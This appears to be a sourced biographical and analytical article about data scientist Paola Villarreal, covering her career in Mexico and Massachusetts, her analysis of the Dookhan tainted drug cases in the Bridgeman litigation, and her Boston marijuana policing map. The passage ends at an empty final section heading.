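# Paola Villarreal: Data Scientist in Law, Civil Rights and Mexican Public Service

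## Career and honours

Paola Villarreal is a Mexican programmer and data scientist who taught herself to code and has worked for governments, companies and non-profits in Mexico and the United States. In 2017 the highest court of Massachusetts cited her best-known work, an analysis of tainted drug cases she did for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts (ACLUM).

Most accounts of Villarreal's career are short biographies, and they disagree on small points. The most reliable account is her own, in the *Corrected Affidavit of Paola Villarreal*, which she signed on 30 June 2016 for the drug litigation. It lists her earlier posts but doesn't date the Mexican ones, so those dates have to come from other sources.

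### Programming and government work in Mexico

Villarreal grew up in Mexico City. She taught herself to program at 12 and was working as a web-page designer at 15, according to MIT Technology Review's *Paola Villarreal*, a profile that accompanied a 2018 award. She gave the same ages in a lunchtime talk at Harvard, which Privacy SOS's *Technology in the service of liberty and justice* (2016) advertised for 1 November 2016. According to a blogger's notes on the talk, Joho the Blog's *Paola Villarreal on Public Interest in Data Science*, she said she could start at 12 because she had access to the internet. In the affidavit, she dated her work as a systems programmer from 1999. This is consistent with the Harvard Gazette's *Sifting data, seeking justice*, a January 2017 profile that gave her age as 32, which means she turned 15 around 1999.

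According to the Harvard Gazette, Villarreal was a systems administrator in the internet office of Mexico's Presidency in 2004 and 2005, when she was about 20. She concentrated on making sure that the servers could handle up to 20,000 simultaneous users. Her exact title is less certain. She is "director of IT for the president's office" in the blogger's notes, but "Sub-director of Computer Systems" in her affidavit. The affidavit is probably more reliable, because she swore to it and because the blogger warns that live notes miss things and paraphrase badly. The blogger could easily have missed the "sub-". At 20, she is also more likely to have been a sub-director who looked after the servers than the head of IT.

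While in that job, she belonged to the team that first proposed Creative Commons licences as best practice for government websites, according to Creative Commons' *Announcing Paola Villarreal as Director of Product Engineering* (2017). Authors use these ready-made copyright licences to set out in advance what others may do with a work. She has taken part in the organisation's Mexican community since 2005.

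Villarreal credits her start to open source, software whose code anyone may read, change and share. "Open source changed my life," she told the Harvard Gazette, adding that she had learned everything she knew about computers and programs through it. When someone at the Harvard talk asked about her passion for social justice, she said she had asked herself how she got the chance to work for the president's office so young, and decided that she owed it to open source.

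Open data is data that a government publishes in a form anyone can use. Villarreal first encountered the lack of it as a bike-share user. At 26, so in about 2010 or 2011, she arrived at a public bike-share station in Mexico City and found no bikes left. The scheme posted information about its stations online, but in an obscure format. She wrote a mobile app that read it and showed where bikes were available, then shared the app with friends. It became so popular that city officials sought to buy it. The Gazette put the payment at "six digits" but did not say whether that was in pesos or dollars.

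According to the affidavit, she also worked in the private sector as a software engineer and had her own business advising clients on digital systems. One employer was Xamarin, a US company that made tools for building mobile apps. Creative Commons describes her job there as iOS developer, writing software for Apple's phones, but gives no dates.

In 2013 and 2014 she worked on publishing open data at the Laboratorio para la Ciudad, the Mexico City government's innovation lab. Her title is given as Executive Director of Technical Innovation in the affidavit and as director of Technological Innovation in MIT Technology Review, probably because of translation. She ran the Code for Mexico City Fellowship, a civic-technology programme, and designed and built the Data Lab, an open data portal with an API. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program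 can send to another to get data. It lets an app fetch the figures it needs, where a portal without one only offers files for people to download. The app's programmer does not have to start by working out somebody else's obscure format, as Villarreal had to with the bikes.

### Fellowships in Massachusetts

Villarreal moved to the United States in 2015 on a Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellowship. The Ford Foundation and Mozilla had set up the programme to place technologists in civil-society organisations for ten months. On 8 June 2015 Mozilla (2015) announced the first six fellows and named ACLUM as Villarreal's host.

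The fellowship was a paid placement, not a course of study. Each fellow received $60,000 in ten monthly instalments, with supplements for housing, relocation, health insurance and childcare, according to *Open Web Fellows*, Mozilla's report on the first year. Neither Mozilla nor the host organisation employed the fellows. The programme drew 553 applications from 87 countries for six places. Mozilla's reviewers narrowed the pool to 80 based on interest and skill, the host organisations together chose 25 semi-finalists, and Mozilla made its offers after interviews that the hosts joined. ACLUM, as Villarreal's host, therefore helped choose her.

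The programme opened with an induction in Washington in June 2015 and closed with presentations at the Ford Foundation's headquarters in Manhattan in early May 2016. Villarreal seems to have started at ACLUM after the induction, since the Harvard Gazette dates her work there from September 2015. Mozilla required its fellows to work openly, so they blogged about their progress and published their code on GitHub, where other programmers could copy and adapt it. Villarreal's main project, Data for Justice, turned police and justice data into tools and evidence for lawyers, advocates and the public. Towards the end of the fellowship, she told Mozilla that her access to its tools, people and support was "a life-changing experience".

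ACLUM kept her on after the closing event. In the affidavit, about eight weeks later, she described herself as a data science fellow there who wrote programs to analyse criminal justice data under the supervision of its lawyers. Privacy SOS credited the Ford Foundation with sponsoring that work; its announcement of the November talk came from ACLUM's office.

In the autumn of 2016 Villarreal added two university fellowships, one of them at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research centre that studies digital technology and its effects on society. Fellows there spend a year on their own projects, mostly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, alongside the centre's faculty, students and staff. The centre announced that Villarreal would focus on Data for Justice. Rebecca Tabasky, who managed its community programmes, told the Gazette that Villarreal's use of new data tools to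 study racial and social inequality had caught the centre's attention.

Villarreal's Harvard fellowship lasted one academic year. The Berkman Klein Center listed her for 2017–18 as a returning affiliate rather than a fellow. Later biographies tend to mention the fellowship without dates, which can make it look longer than it was.

The sources differ on which part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hosted Villarreal's other fellowship. In the affidavit, she wrote that she had a fellowship at MIT's Media Lab, due to begin that autumn. A biography at Platform.coop, a site about cooperatively owned online platforms, places her at the Open Documentary Lab, which belongs to MIT's Comparative Media Studies programme. The sworn affidavit establishes that MIT had awarded her a fellowship, but she signed it before she started. The biography describes a position she held when it was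 written, so it may be the better guide to where she ended up. Neither source gives an end date.

### Creative Commons and after

In June 2017 Villarreal became the first Director of Product Engineering at Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the licences her team had recommended to the Mexican government more than a decade before. Her job was to lead its software development, beginning with CC Search, a tool for finding works that people may reuse. On 4 December 2018 Creative Commons (2018) introduced Kriti Godey as its Director of Engineering, thanked the departing Villarreal for the team she had helped to build, and wished her success in an unnamed new role.

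By 2019 she was back in Mexican public service, at the National Council of Science and Technology (Conacyt), where she led data science work.

Her employment since then is unclear. The online annual report of XPRIZE, a US foundation that runs technology competitions, includes an undated biography of her, XPRIZE's *Paola Villarreal*. It describes her as Conacyt's former head of data science and engineering and mentions no role at XPRIZE. It also credits her with over 22 years of experience, which would date it to 2021 or later if counted from 1999, the year given in her affidavit. The most recent first-hand account is TecScience's *When Data Science Stands on the Side of Justice* (2025), an interview published on 14 October 2025 in the Tec de Monterrey university's science magazine. It took place at the Monterrey International Book Fair, where Villarreal was presenting a book on artificial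 intelligence. The interviewer calls her a data scientist and a programmer but names no current employer.

### Honours

Villarreal was among the 2018 winners of Innovators Under 35 Latin America, for Data for Justice. The award comes from the Spanish-language edition of MIT Technology Review, a magazine that MIT owns, and is separate from her fellowship at the university.

The Berkman Klein Center (2018) reported in November of that year that she had won in the Visionary category, and TecScience gives the same category, but the magazine's own profile carries the label "Internet & web". Both are probably right, with one label describing the type of innovator and the other the field of work. Gustavo Reyes, a jury member and manager of Wayra Venezuela, part of a network that backs start-ups, said he valued her work because she "combines in the same perspective the use of technology to solve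 social problem".

A year later the BBC (2019) put her on its 100 Women list, which it describes as a selection of inspiring and influential women from around the world. The BBC's team drew up a shortlist from its own suggestions and those of the World Service's language teams. It looked for women who had made headlines or influenced important stories over the previous 12 months, and for achievements that would not necessarily make the news. It then assessed the names for their fit with the year's theme, the "Female Future", and for regional balance. The list is not in order of merit, and TecScience overstates the honour by calling the women the 100 most influential in the world.

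The BBC said it included Villarreal because she had "helped reverse 20,000 racially-biased drugs convictions" by developing Data for Justice, which it described as a tool with an interactive map comparing police activity in white and minority neighbourhoods. Some accounts wrongly give maternal health as the reason, but that is the field of Veronique Thouvenot, a Chilean health expert two places above Villarreal in the alphabetical list. In the comment with her entry, Villarreal argued that there was still time to use data and technology to give power to people whom history had forgotten. Otherwise, she warned, these tools would "only automate the status quo".

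The BBC and the shorter notices of the 2018 award conflate two pieces of Villarreal's work. MIT Technology Review describes them separately, as a map that compared marijuana arrests in Boston with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods, and an analysis that identified the people affected by a chemist's misconduct in a state drug laboratory. The Berkman Klein Center credits a single tool with reversing 20,000 sentences that rested on discriminatory arrests, and the BBC says the map helped to undo the convictions. The affidavit Villarreal gave as evidence in the drug litigation contains no map of police activity, and it sorts the cases by county, year and type of offence, not by race.

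## The analysis of tainted drug cases in Massachusetts

### The Dookhan scandal and the Bridgeman lawsuit

The lawsuit that Villarreal worked on grew out of the misconduct of Annie Dookhan, a chemist who joined the Hinton laboratory in Boston in November 2003. The laboratory tested suspected drugs for criminal cases. Dookhan's supervisors took her off testing in June 2011, and the following year she confessed to "dry labbing", which meant grouping samples that looked alike, testing a few of them and reporting results for all. She also admitted turning negative samples into positive ones on at least a few occasions. In November 2013 she pleaded guilty to evidence tampering and other charges, and a judge sentenced her to three to five years in prison. This history comes from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's 2017 decision in the lawsuit, *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney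 for the Suffolk District*.

Dookhan had handled samples in more than 40,000 cases and could not reliably say which ones she had tested properly. So in 2014 the court ruled that defendants who could show that Dookhan had signed the drug certificate as an analyst no longer had to prove misconduct in their own case. But each defendant still had to file a motion, and those who had pleaded guilty also had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial had they known what she was doing.

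Kevin Bridgeman and two other defendants had sued in January 2014 to shift that burden. In *Bridgeman et. al v. District Attorney for Suffolk County et. al* (2014), the ACLU argued that because Dookhan had worked for the state, the state should repair the damage, beginning with the prosecutors who had relied on her laboratory. The state's public defender agency, the Committee for Public Counsel Services (CPCS), joined the suit and asked the court for a global remedy, which would vacate all the affected drug convictions at once. The court would then either dismiss the cases with prejudice, so that prosecutors could never bring the same charges again, or give prosecutors a year to retry them.

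In May 2015, the court declined to adopt a global remedy "at this time". A year later, on a judge's orders, the seven district attorneys whose counties had used Dookhan's work handed over lists of more than 20,000 defendants in their Dookhan cases. CPCS said it could not find lawyers for so many people and, together with ACLUM's clients, asked the court to reconsider. Villarreal's task was to tell the court how many cases there were and what kind they were.

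### Merging the lists

Villarreal had to combine two sets of records to find out what had happened in the Dookhan cases. The prosecutors' lists identified the cases Dookhan had worked on. The Trial Court's files gave the charges and outcomes of all drug cases opened between January 2003 and June 2011, but didn't name the chemist. Villarreal therefore had to look up each case on the prosecutors' lists in the court's files.

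The lookup relied on the docket number, the reference number a court gives a case, but each office recorded it differently. Most lists had one row per case, but Essex County's had one row per charge. Middlesex County's apparently had one row per drug certificate per defendant, so one row could hold up to seven docket numbers and the same number could appear in several rows. Some docket fields also contained initials and other stray text. Villarreal wrote that it took weeks to turn the lists into data she could process.

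Most of that work was normalisation, which means putting records from different sources into one format so that they can be matched. In an invented example, case number 123 of 2010 in Middlesex Superior Court might appear on a prosecutor's list as MICR1000123, where MI stands for Middlesex, CR for criminal and 10 for the year. The Trial Court would write it as 1081CR00123, with the year first and then 81, its code for that court. A program comparing the two numbers character by character would not match them. Villarreal wrote scripts that recognised the prosecutors' various formats and rewrote the adult docket numbers in the Trial Court's style. She left the juvenile numbers unchanged because their formats varied too much to fix in the time she had.

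The result was a single list of 24,483 cases, with one docket number per row. Suffolk County, which includes Boston, had 8,690 of them, and Dukes County had the fewest, with 61. Villarreal called the list "imperfect" and thought it too short because it left out people whose convictions had already been vacated, cases with garbled docket numbers and cases that prosecutors had failed to identify.

She then matched 23,735 of the cases, or 97%, to the court data. But the prosecutors had also disagreed about what counted as an adverse disposition, an outcome that goes against the defendant. Chris Irwin, a paralegal in the Middlesex office, said in a sworn statement that the office had put open cases and defaults on its adverse list because they might yet end badly for the defendant. The prosecutors submitted the statement with the *Affidavit of Robert P. Kidd* (2016).

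Villarreal and ACLUM's lawyers went through every outcome code in the adult court data and marked it as adverse or not. They counted guilty findings as adverse, along with admissions to sufficient facts, in which a defendant concedes that the evidence could support a guilty finding. They also counted cases "continued without a finding", in which the judge puts off the verdict and usually dismisses the charge if the defendant stays out of trouble. They did not count acquittals, ordinary dismissals, pretrial probation, or an entry that read "fix this code", apparently a placeholder.

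### What the June affidavit showed

Villarreal could now measure Dookhan's share of the state's drug cases. She used 2004 to 2010, the full calendar years Dookhan worked at the laboratory. She also sorted the Dookhan cases by type of offence.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dookhan cases among all adverse drug cases in the state, 2004–2010 | 20,229 of 121,749 | 17% |
| The same, in counties that used the Hinton laboratory | 20,229 of 79,979 | 25% |
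| Dookhan cases with an adverse disposition for possession and none for distribution | 12,701 of 20,596 | 62% |
| Dookhan cases with an adverse disposition for distribution | 7,598 of 20,596 | 37% |
| Adverse drug dispositions in Dookhan cases that were for possession | 20,969 of 37,525 | 56% |

The claim that Dookhan "tainted" one in six Massachusetts drug cases comes from the 17% figure. A case counts as tainted if she was the primary or secondary chemist, whether or not she faked the result. Nobody could have counted the cases in which she did. Her share varied considerably by place and year. In Norfolk County in 2010, it was just over half (336 of 665 cases).

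"One in four" also refers to two different figures. One is the 25% in the table. The other, which the ACLU used in public, adds cases from the state's Amherst laboratory, where a second chemist, Sonja Farak, had taken drug evidence for her own use. Villarreal combined her count with a CPCS estimate of the Amherst cases and calculated that together they made up 28% of all adverse drug cases in the state.

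The possession figure has a small flaw. Villarreal wrote that she started this part of the analysis from the 20,229 cases in the first row, but she calculated with 20,596, which also differs from her total of 20,927 for the whole period from 2003 to 2011. She may have drawn the samples from different lists. Her table has 2,340 Dookhan cases for Bristol County in 2004–2010, more than the 2,255 on that county's adverse list, so she probably counted some cases from elsewhere, perhaps from the lists that prosecutors had labelled non-adverse. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, since dividing 12,701 by any of the three totals gives between 61% and 63%.

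She also looked at mandatory minimum sentences, which judges cannot reduce. Prosecutors had brought at least one charge carrying such a sentence in 5,665 of the 20,596 cases, but only 1,791 of those ended in an adverse disposition on such a charge. The gap was widest for dealing near a school or park, which was charged in 4,520 cases and led to an adverse disposition in 405. This pattern would be expected if prosecutors often used heavy charges to obtain pleas to lighter ones, though the reason any particular defendant pleaded guilty can't be determined from the figures.

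### The dispute over the count

The prosecutors responded in August 2016 with their own affidavits. They argued that the courts had been handling individual motions well, and counted about 1,431 since the autumn of 2012. Robert Kidd, a Bristol County prosecutor, used Villarreal's 62% figure to argue that the flood of motions CPCS feared would not come, because people with old possession convictions would seldom want to reopen them. Kidd called her "Mr. Villarreal" and misread her table, giving 12,998 as the number of distribution cases when it was the number without a distribution disposition. He added that his office would have little interest in opposing motions to vacate simple possession convictions.

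In *Affidavit of Paola Villarreal*, signed on 15 August, Villarreal tested whether four years of litigation had shrunk the list. She looked for cases with a new drug disposition since 30 August 2012, when the scandal became public, and found 647. In 555 of them, at least one adverse drug disposition remained, perhaps because the defendant had pleaded guilty again to a lesser charge. Only 92 defendants' cases had ended with no adverse drug disposition, which left 24,391 on the list.

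Villarreal used the 92 to show that the adverse lists did not contain thousands of cases that the courts had already dealt with, not to count everyone who had won relief. Plymouth County reported that it had dropped 132 Dookhan cases, but only two of the cases she found came from its adverse list. The other dropped cases had presumably never been on that list.

She also used the court codes in the docket numbers to work out where prosecutors had brought the cases. District courts, which handle the less serious charges, accounted for 22,194 of the 24,483 cases (91%).

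In its brief to the court, the Committee for Public Counsel Services (2016) used Villarreal's figures to argue that Dookhan had tainted one in six drug cases. It also argued that most of the convictions involved poor people guilty only of possession. The claim about possession is based on Villarreal's work, but the description of the defendants as poor must come from another source, since neither of her affidavits deals with income.

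The district attorneys wanted the judges to disregard her analysis. O'Neil, Bender and colleagues (2016), in *Brief for the Respondents*, called the figure of 24,000 cases "dubious at best". They complained that nobody had peer-reviewed the work or cross-examined her on it, and that the court had released its data only to help identify defendants. In 2025 Villarreal told TecScience that she had managed to analyse the databases, which the state's attorneys hadn't wanted her to do.

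Some of their objections had substance. Six days before Villarreal signed her second affidavit, the court had ruled that a defendant who pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed the certificate could not blame the plea on Dookhan. Villarreal had not removed such defendants from the lists. O'Neil and colleagues also pointed out that a possession conviction may have begun as a distribution charge, and that Villarreal had ignored offences outside the drug laws, a limit she had disclosed herself. Her 62% therefore describes how the drug charges ended, not everything the defendants had done. The prosecutors were also right that a case continued without a finding is not a conviction under Massachusetts law, so "24,000 convictions" is loose shorthand for what she counted.

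The two sides' totals, however, were very close. The prosecutors' tally, which the court reported in note 11 of its opinion, was 24,577 cases and 20,544 defendants, 186 cases more than Villarreal's. The prosecutors said the lists were too long because they included early pleas, co-defendants and people who had already filed motions. The other side said errors in the prosecutors' data made the lists too short. The court saw no need to decide, since even on the prosecutors' estimates close to 20,000 people might be entitled to relief.

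The prosecutors' review in 2017 suggests that the lists were indeed somewhat too long. The prosecutors removed the early pleas and the people whose claims a court had already decided, leaving slightly fewer than 22,000 cases. That is about a tenth below Villarreal's figure, which is not enough to have changed the court's reasoning.

### How the judges used her work

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled on 18 January 2017 and gave neither side what it wanted. Chief Justice Gants, writing for the majority, rejected the status quo. Prosecutors had recently sent about 21,000 letters telling defendants of their rights, but only 20 defendants had responded with motions. Gants attributed the low response to the letters, which did not mention the right to a lawyer and included a poor Spanish translation. According to an interpreter who examined it, the phrase for "criminal clerk's office"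 described a clerk who was a violent felon.

But Gants also rejected the global remedy. Dismissal with prejudice was "very strong medicine", he wrote, and fair trials were still possible if prosecutors retested the drugs or used other evidence. Dismissal without prejudice would expose people to a new trial they had not asked for.

Instead he gave the district attorneys 90 days to review their lists and file three letters. The first would name the defendants who did not qualify, the second would list the convictions that the prosecutors wanted dismissed with prejudice, and the third would list the convictions they wanted to keep. For every conviction in the third letter, they had to certify that they could prove what the drug was without Dookhan's work. They also had to pay for new notices to those defendants, and CPCS had to find lawyers for any who wanted to challenge their convictions but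 could not afford one.

This plan could work only if the prosecutors dropped a great many cases, and Villarreal's analysis was useful here. Gants noted that most of the convictions appeared to be for possession alone, that about 90% came from the lower courts and that virtually all the defendants had served their sentences. In note 24 he named Villarreal as the source of the possession figure. He added that a prosecutor, asked at the hearing whether most of the cases were for simple possession, had said he did not know.

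In the note, Gants mistakenly wrote that 62% of the adverse drug dispositions were for possession alone. In Villarreal's affidavit, 62% is the share of cases. One case can have several dispositions, and possession accounted for 56% of dispositions, still a majority. Note 11 also wrongly credits the count of 24,391 to "the CPCS data analyst". The figure is Villarreal's, and she worked for ACLUM.

Justices Lenk and Hines also relied on her work in their separate opinions. Lenk agreed with the majority but urged prosecutors to dismiss, at a minimum, the simple possession cases in which people had served their time, citing note 24. Hines dissented because she wanted the global remedy. She argued that most defendants had probably finished their sentences, so mass dismissal would pose little danger to the public. To support this, she used the 62% and 91% figures, which she attributed to an unnamed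 data science fellow at ACLUM.

### Popular accounts and the record

Each side could find something to like in the ruling. The Suffolk County District Attorney (2017), Daniel Conley, said the court had once again rejected mass dismissal. The ACLU's *State Supreme Court Calls For District Attorneys To Dismiss Thousands of Tainted Dookhan Convictions* called the ruling "a major victory". Both readings were fair, but later accounts mention only the victory and wrongly describe it as a court order to throw out the convictions immediately.

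The prosecutors filed their letters three months later, on 18 April 2017. Margot Botsford, a retired justice overseeing the process, reported in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *First Report of the Special Master* (2017) that they had given up more than 21,500 of slightly fewer than 22,000 cases, or about 98%. The next day Justice Gaziano vacated the convictions in those cases and dismissed the cases with prejudice in the court's *Declaratory Judgment* (2017).

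The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's press release of 20 April, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017), gives the official count as 21,587 cases. The final number may be slightly different, because on 1 June Gaziano replaced his order with the court's *Amended Declaratory Judgment* (2017), which included additions from Middlesex and Bristol but gave no new total.

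The popular story departs furthest from the record on race. TecScience described the dismissals as covering more than 22,000 convictions "of Black and Latino individuals" and linked them to racial discrimination, and the BBC had also called the convictions racially biased. The court based the dismissals on Dookhan's misconduct. Neither Villarreal's June affidavit nor her August one contains an analysis by race, and the prosecutors observed in their brief that the record had no demographic data at all. Hines mentioned the racial impact of sentencing in a footnote as a general matter of public trust, but added that racial bias had not been documented. Drug enforcement may still have fallen more heavily on Black and Latino people, and they may have been overrepresented among the defendants, but the case did not test either claim. The racial element of the popular story probably comes from the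 Boston marijuana map.

The mass dismissals gave people cleaner records but probably released few of them from prison. Villarreal told TecScience that more and more people regained their freedom over the years, and some defendants did get out early in the first wave of individual motions. By 2017, however, Gants thought that few if any were still in prison on a tainted conviction. A cleaner record still matters a lot, because a drug conviction can lead to deportation and can make a person lose a job, public housing or student aid.

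Villarreal said in the same interview that the court named her in its ruling and said her analysis had convinced it to throw out 95% of the convictions. Note 24 does name her, but the January opinion has no such percentage, and the judges who signed it had just refused to throw out the convictions themselves. Among the later documents, neither of Gaziano's orders mentions her or a 95% share, and Botsford's numbers come to 98%. The only 95% in Villarreal's affidavits is the share of the 647 relitigated cases that the courts had disposed of before their May 2015 ruling.

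A judge may have said something like this at a hearing, and Villarreal's description of the lawyers turning round when they heard her name fits that setting. But she is more likely combining her memories of the January opinion, which cited her, and the April dismissals, which came close to the share she remembers.

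## The Boston marijuana map and public-interest data science

Villarreal's map of marijuana policing in Boston and her analysis of the drug cases both came out of Data for Justice. The map used different data and is weaker evidence for the claims people have made about it. Villarreal presented both at the Berkman Klein Center on 1 November 2016, in a talk on what she called public-interest data science.

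### What Villarreal meant by the term

According to the notes at Joho the Blog, Villarreal defined "public interest" as changing social policy for the good of the public, "especially for the underdog", and "data science" as extracting knowledge from data with mathematics, statistics and computing. She wanted data scientists to do public-interest data science together with lawyers, advocates and the communities affected.

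Public-interest data science goes beyond publishing open data, which Villarreal had done in Mexico City. A city can publish its police records just by making them available to download, even if nobody downloads them. Villarreal wanted to make such data "actionable", in the words of *Public Interest Data Science* (2016), the Berkman Klein Center's notice for her talk. She intended it for lawyers, community organisers, journalists and the general public, few of whom could do much with a raw police file.

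Academic statistics also has a different aim. A statistician who studies police stops tries to answer a question, and can respectably conclude that the data are insufficient. Villarreal's stated goal was to "tell a story that can effect social change and justice". She might use the same methods as the statistician, but she told the audience that what counted was having an impact.

She described the work in eight steps: get the data, normalise it, process it, analyse it, visualise it, share it ("socialize it"), inform change and make the change last. Getting the data may take a public records request. She told TecScience in 2025 that normalisation may be the hardest part, because one source may spell a name with an "s" and another with a "z", or two agencies may use different codes for the same area. A map of policing has a similar problem. Police record where each incident happened, while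 the census counts residents by area, so a programmer has to work out which area each incident falls in before comparing the two. Villarreal's tools included R and Stata for statistics, PostGIS for location databases, Tableau for charts, and her own software, the Augmented Narrative Toolkit (ANT).

The last three steps depend on other people. In the drug cases, the audience was a court, and dismissal with prejudice made the change last. For other projects, Villarreal recommended reaching out to journalists, organisers, officials and lawmakers. When asked whether she brought journalists in early, she said there had not been much interaction with them yet.

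Villarreal also said it was crucial to identify the communities affected by a problem and have them help design the solution. Her 2025 interview suggests that this is because a team that includes activists, lawyers and researchers as well as data scientists can understand the context of a problem, set the right objectives and plan for the long term. When someone at the talk asked why communities were not involved more often, she replied that it was hard and expensive, and that data scientists were often far removed from community organising. Her own map may also have lacked community involvement. The accounts of it name Villarreal as the developer and ACLUM as the publisher, but mention no residents' group that helped design it.

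### How the map worked

ACLUM released the map on 27 October 2016, while Massachusetts voters were deciding on Question 4, a ballot measure to legalise marijuana. ACLUM had endorsed the Yes campaign. The map combined daily reports from the Boston Police Department with census data on who lived where, so users could compare police activity in white and minority neighbourhoods. At least one online biography wrongly places these neighbourhoods in Mexico.

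Police in Boston dealt with an average of 13 people a week over marijuana, according to the ACLU's *New live map shows 13 marijuana incidents and arrests in Boston weekly* (2016). That would be nearly 700 a year. Not all of these encounters were arrests, as MIT Technology Review implies. The state had decriminalised possession of less than an ounce after a 2008 vote, and ACLUM said the map also showed where police had stopped people or written them up.

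To protect privacy, Villarreal blurred the locations of incidents across a grid of about half a mile, as she told the Harvard audience. This makes it harder to work out whose home or street corner the police visited, but it also obscures the boundary between neighbouring areas with different populations. The court had impounded the drug-case data, so it needed stricter handling, and she protected it with security measures instead of blurring.

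ANT let users analyse a set of data visually and build a narrative around it, and was meant for people without advanced programming skills. The Harvard Gazette reported that building the map had produced a visualisation framework, probably ANT, that other cities might eventually use. At Harvard, Villarreal was also developing tools to explore inequality in health, education, housing and transport around Boston.

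The map was partly a reply to Senator Lewis, a prominent opponent of Question 4, who had said of adults who smoked marijuana at home, "No one's bothering them today." The ACLU of Massachusetts' *New maps show racial disparities in marijuana policing in Boston* called this "simply untrue". The map did show that police were still spending time on marijuana. But Lewis was talking about people in their own homes, and the map's half-mile squares can't show whether an incident took place in a home or on the street.

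### Racial disparity and proven bias

The map showed that marijuana-related police incidents were concentrated in neighbourhoods where more people of colour live. This is a racial disparity, which means that something happens more often to one group or, in this case, in the places where that group lives. Calling it bias makes a further claim about the cause, that the police would have acted differently if the residents had been white.

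MIT Technology Review reported a "strong correlation" and a warning of "possible" bias. Villarreal went further in the ACLU's press release, saying the maps confirmed that the current system "unfairly targets communities of color". She may have been right, but the map alone can't establish that.

One difficulty with the map is that it compares places rather than people, so a white visitor whom police stop in a mostly Black neighbourhood adds to that neighbourhood's total. A statewide ACLUM report published the same month provided better evidence about individuals. Black people in Massachusetts were 3.3 times as likely as white people to be arrested for marijuana possession in 2014, up from 2.2 times in 2001, according to GBH's *ACLU report racial disparity in marijuana arrests grew after decriminalization* (2016). The gap grew even though arrests had become rarer since decriminalisation.

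An invented example shows what else one would need to know. Districts A and B each have 10,000 residents, mostly Black and Latino in A and mostly white in B. In one year, police record 120 marijuana incidents in A and 30 in B, so the rate is four times as high in A.

ACLUM mainly argued that people of all races use and sell marijuana at similar rates. If a survey found 1,000 users in each district, different levels of use could not explain the gap. But if officers had patrolled A for 4,000 hours and B for 1,000, they would have recorded three incidents per 100 hours in both districts, and the whole gap would come from where their commanders had sent them.

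Records of calls from residents would help to explain the patrols. The commanders could say they were responding to demand if people in A had called the police four times as often about burglaries and fights, but they would need another explanation if residents of both districts had called equally often.

Even if patrols matched calls, individual officers could treat people differently, and a map of totals would not show it. To detect this, a researcher would need records of individual stops, with the person's race, the reason for the stop, what the officer found and what the officer did next. If officers in A gave white people a warning and Black people a citation for the same amount of marijuana, that would be strong evidence of bias.

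Opponents of legalisation explained where the incidents clustered by saying that people charged with marijuana offences had often come to police attention for something else, such as larceny. ACLUM replied that prosecutors could add marijuana charges to other charges to push defendants into plea deals, and that being stopped was more serious for Black people than for white people. Both points are about the harm a marijuana charge can do, and neither shows that the opponents' explanation was wrong.

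For the ballot question, though, ACLUM did not really need to prove bias. In the example, people in A run four times the risk of a police encounter over marijuana whatever the commanders intended, and a voter could reasonably think that unfair. Bias matters more when someone accuses the police of discrimination or tries to find a way to stop it.

### A controlled study of Boston police encounters

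*An Analysis of Race and Ethnicity Patterns in Boston Police Department* (Fagan, Braga and colleagues, 2015), a study that ACLUM and the Boston Police Department jointly requested, included some of the missing data. It examined 204,739 reports that officers filed between 2007 and 2010. The reports covered people whom officers had stopped, questioned or searched, and people they had only watched. They were not specifically about marijuana.

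The researchers counted the reports in each of 173 census tracts, which are roughly the size of neighbourhoods, for every month of the four years. They then used regression, a statistical method, to test whether a tract's racial make-up predicted the number of reports after accounting for serious crime in the previous month, the number of officers on patrol, social disadvantage and other differences.

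Crime was the strongest predictor, but race still made a difference. For each extra percentage point of Black residents relative to white residents, a tract had about 2.2% more reports. For Hispanic residents the figure was 4.1%. The researchers estimated that a tract where 85% of residents were Black would have 53 more reports a month than one where 15% were. That is a large gap, given that the average tract had only about 23 a month. (The study's summary gives the comparison as an "average" neighbourhood, which is misleading.)

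The researchers also looked at the people named in the reports. Black people had 72.5% more encounters than white people before the researchers controlled for arrest history and gang membership, and 8.8% more afterwards. The true effect of race could be larger than 8.8% because police contact could itself lead to someone being classed as a gang member. The police gave that label to people who scored at least ten points, and each field report of contact with a known gang member was worth two. Five such reports could therefore make someone a gang member in the data, and the regression would then attribute the extra police attention to gang membership rather than race.

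Fagan and colleagues found "racially disparate treatment" but wrote that they could not determine whether bias had caused it, because the records lacked detail. In three-quarters of the reports, officers gave only "investigation person" as the reason, and the forms did not record whether a search had turned up drugs or a weapon. With search results, the researchers could have checked whether officers searched Black people on weaker grounds and so found drugs or weapons less often.

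*Stops and Stares*, the published article by Fagan, Braga and colleagues, favoured bias as an explanation somewhat more strongly. Officers seemed more likely to investigate and search minority suspects of a different race from their own. If officers were only responding to crime rates, their own race should not matter.

The Boston Police Department and the ACLU of Massachusetts, which had both asked for the study, interpreted it differently. The police presented the preliminary findings in *Boston Police Commissioner Announces Field Interrogation and Observation (FIO) Study Results* (2014). They stressed that they were targeting gang members in high-crime areas, but accepted that some racial disparities "must be addressed". The ACLU said the final report confirmed "racially discriminatory" stop-and-frisk practices. The researchers' phrase about disparate treatment gave the ACLU some support,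 but they had left the question of bias open.

The study makes it harder to attribute the pattern on Villarreal's map to crime alone. It isn't conclusive, because its data ended six years before the map appeared and covered all kinds of encounters.

### How to tell a valid map from propaganda

Someone at the Harvard talk asked Villarreal how people could tell whether a visualisation was valid or propaganda. The question was fair, since a campaigning organisation had released the map just before a vote. Villarreal said she didn't know how to answer it. She added that her team published its code, though not everyone could understand it, and that she was keeping her methods simple, without AI or deep learning.

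Publishing the code helps because programmers can check that the map counts what it is supposed to count, and a simple count is easier to check than the output of a complicated model. But readers are most likely to go wrong by taking the map as proof of bias, since it omits the patrol levels and residents' calls that might explain the pattern. Correct code doesn't prevent that mistake, so a note beside the map listing what it left out would have helped most readers more than the code.

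Kade Crockford, who directed ACLUM's Technology for Liberty Program, made a more modest case for the map in the Harvard Gazette. Crockford said the map was not a complete account but might lead organisers and politicians to ask harder questions, such as why the police were not arresting white people who used or sold drugs. The map works well as a way to raise that question.

### ANT and Data for Justice after Villarreal left

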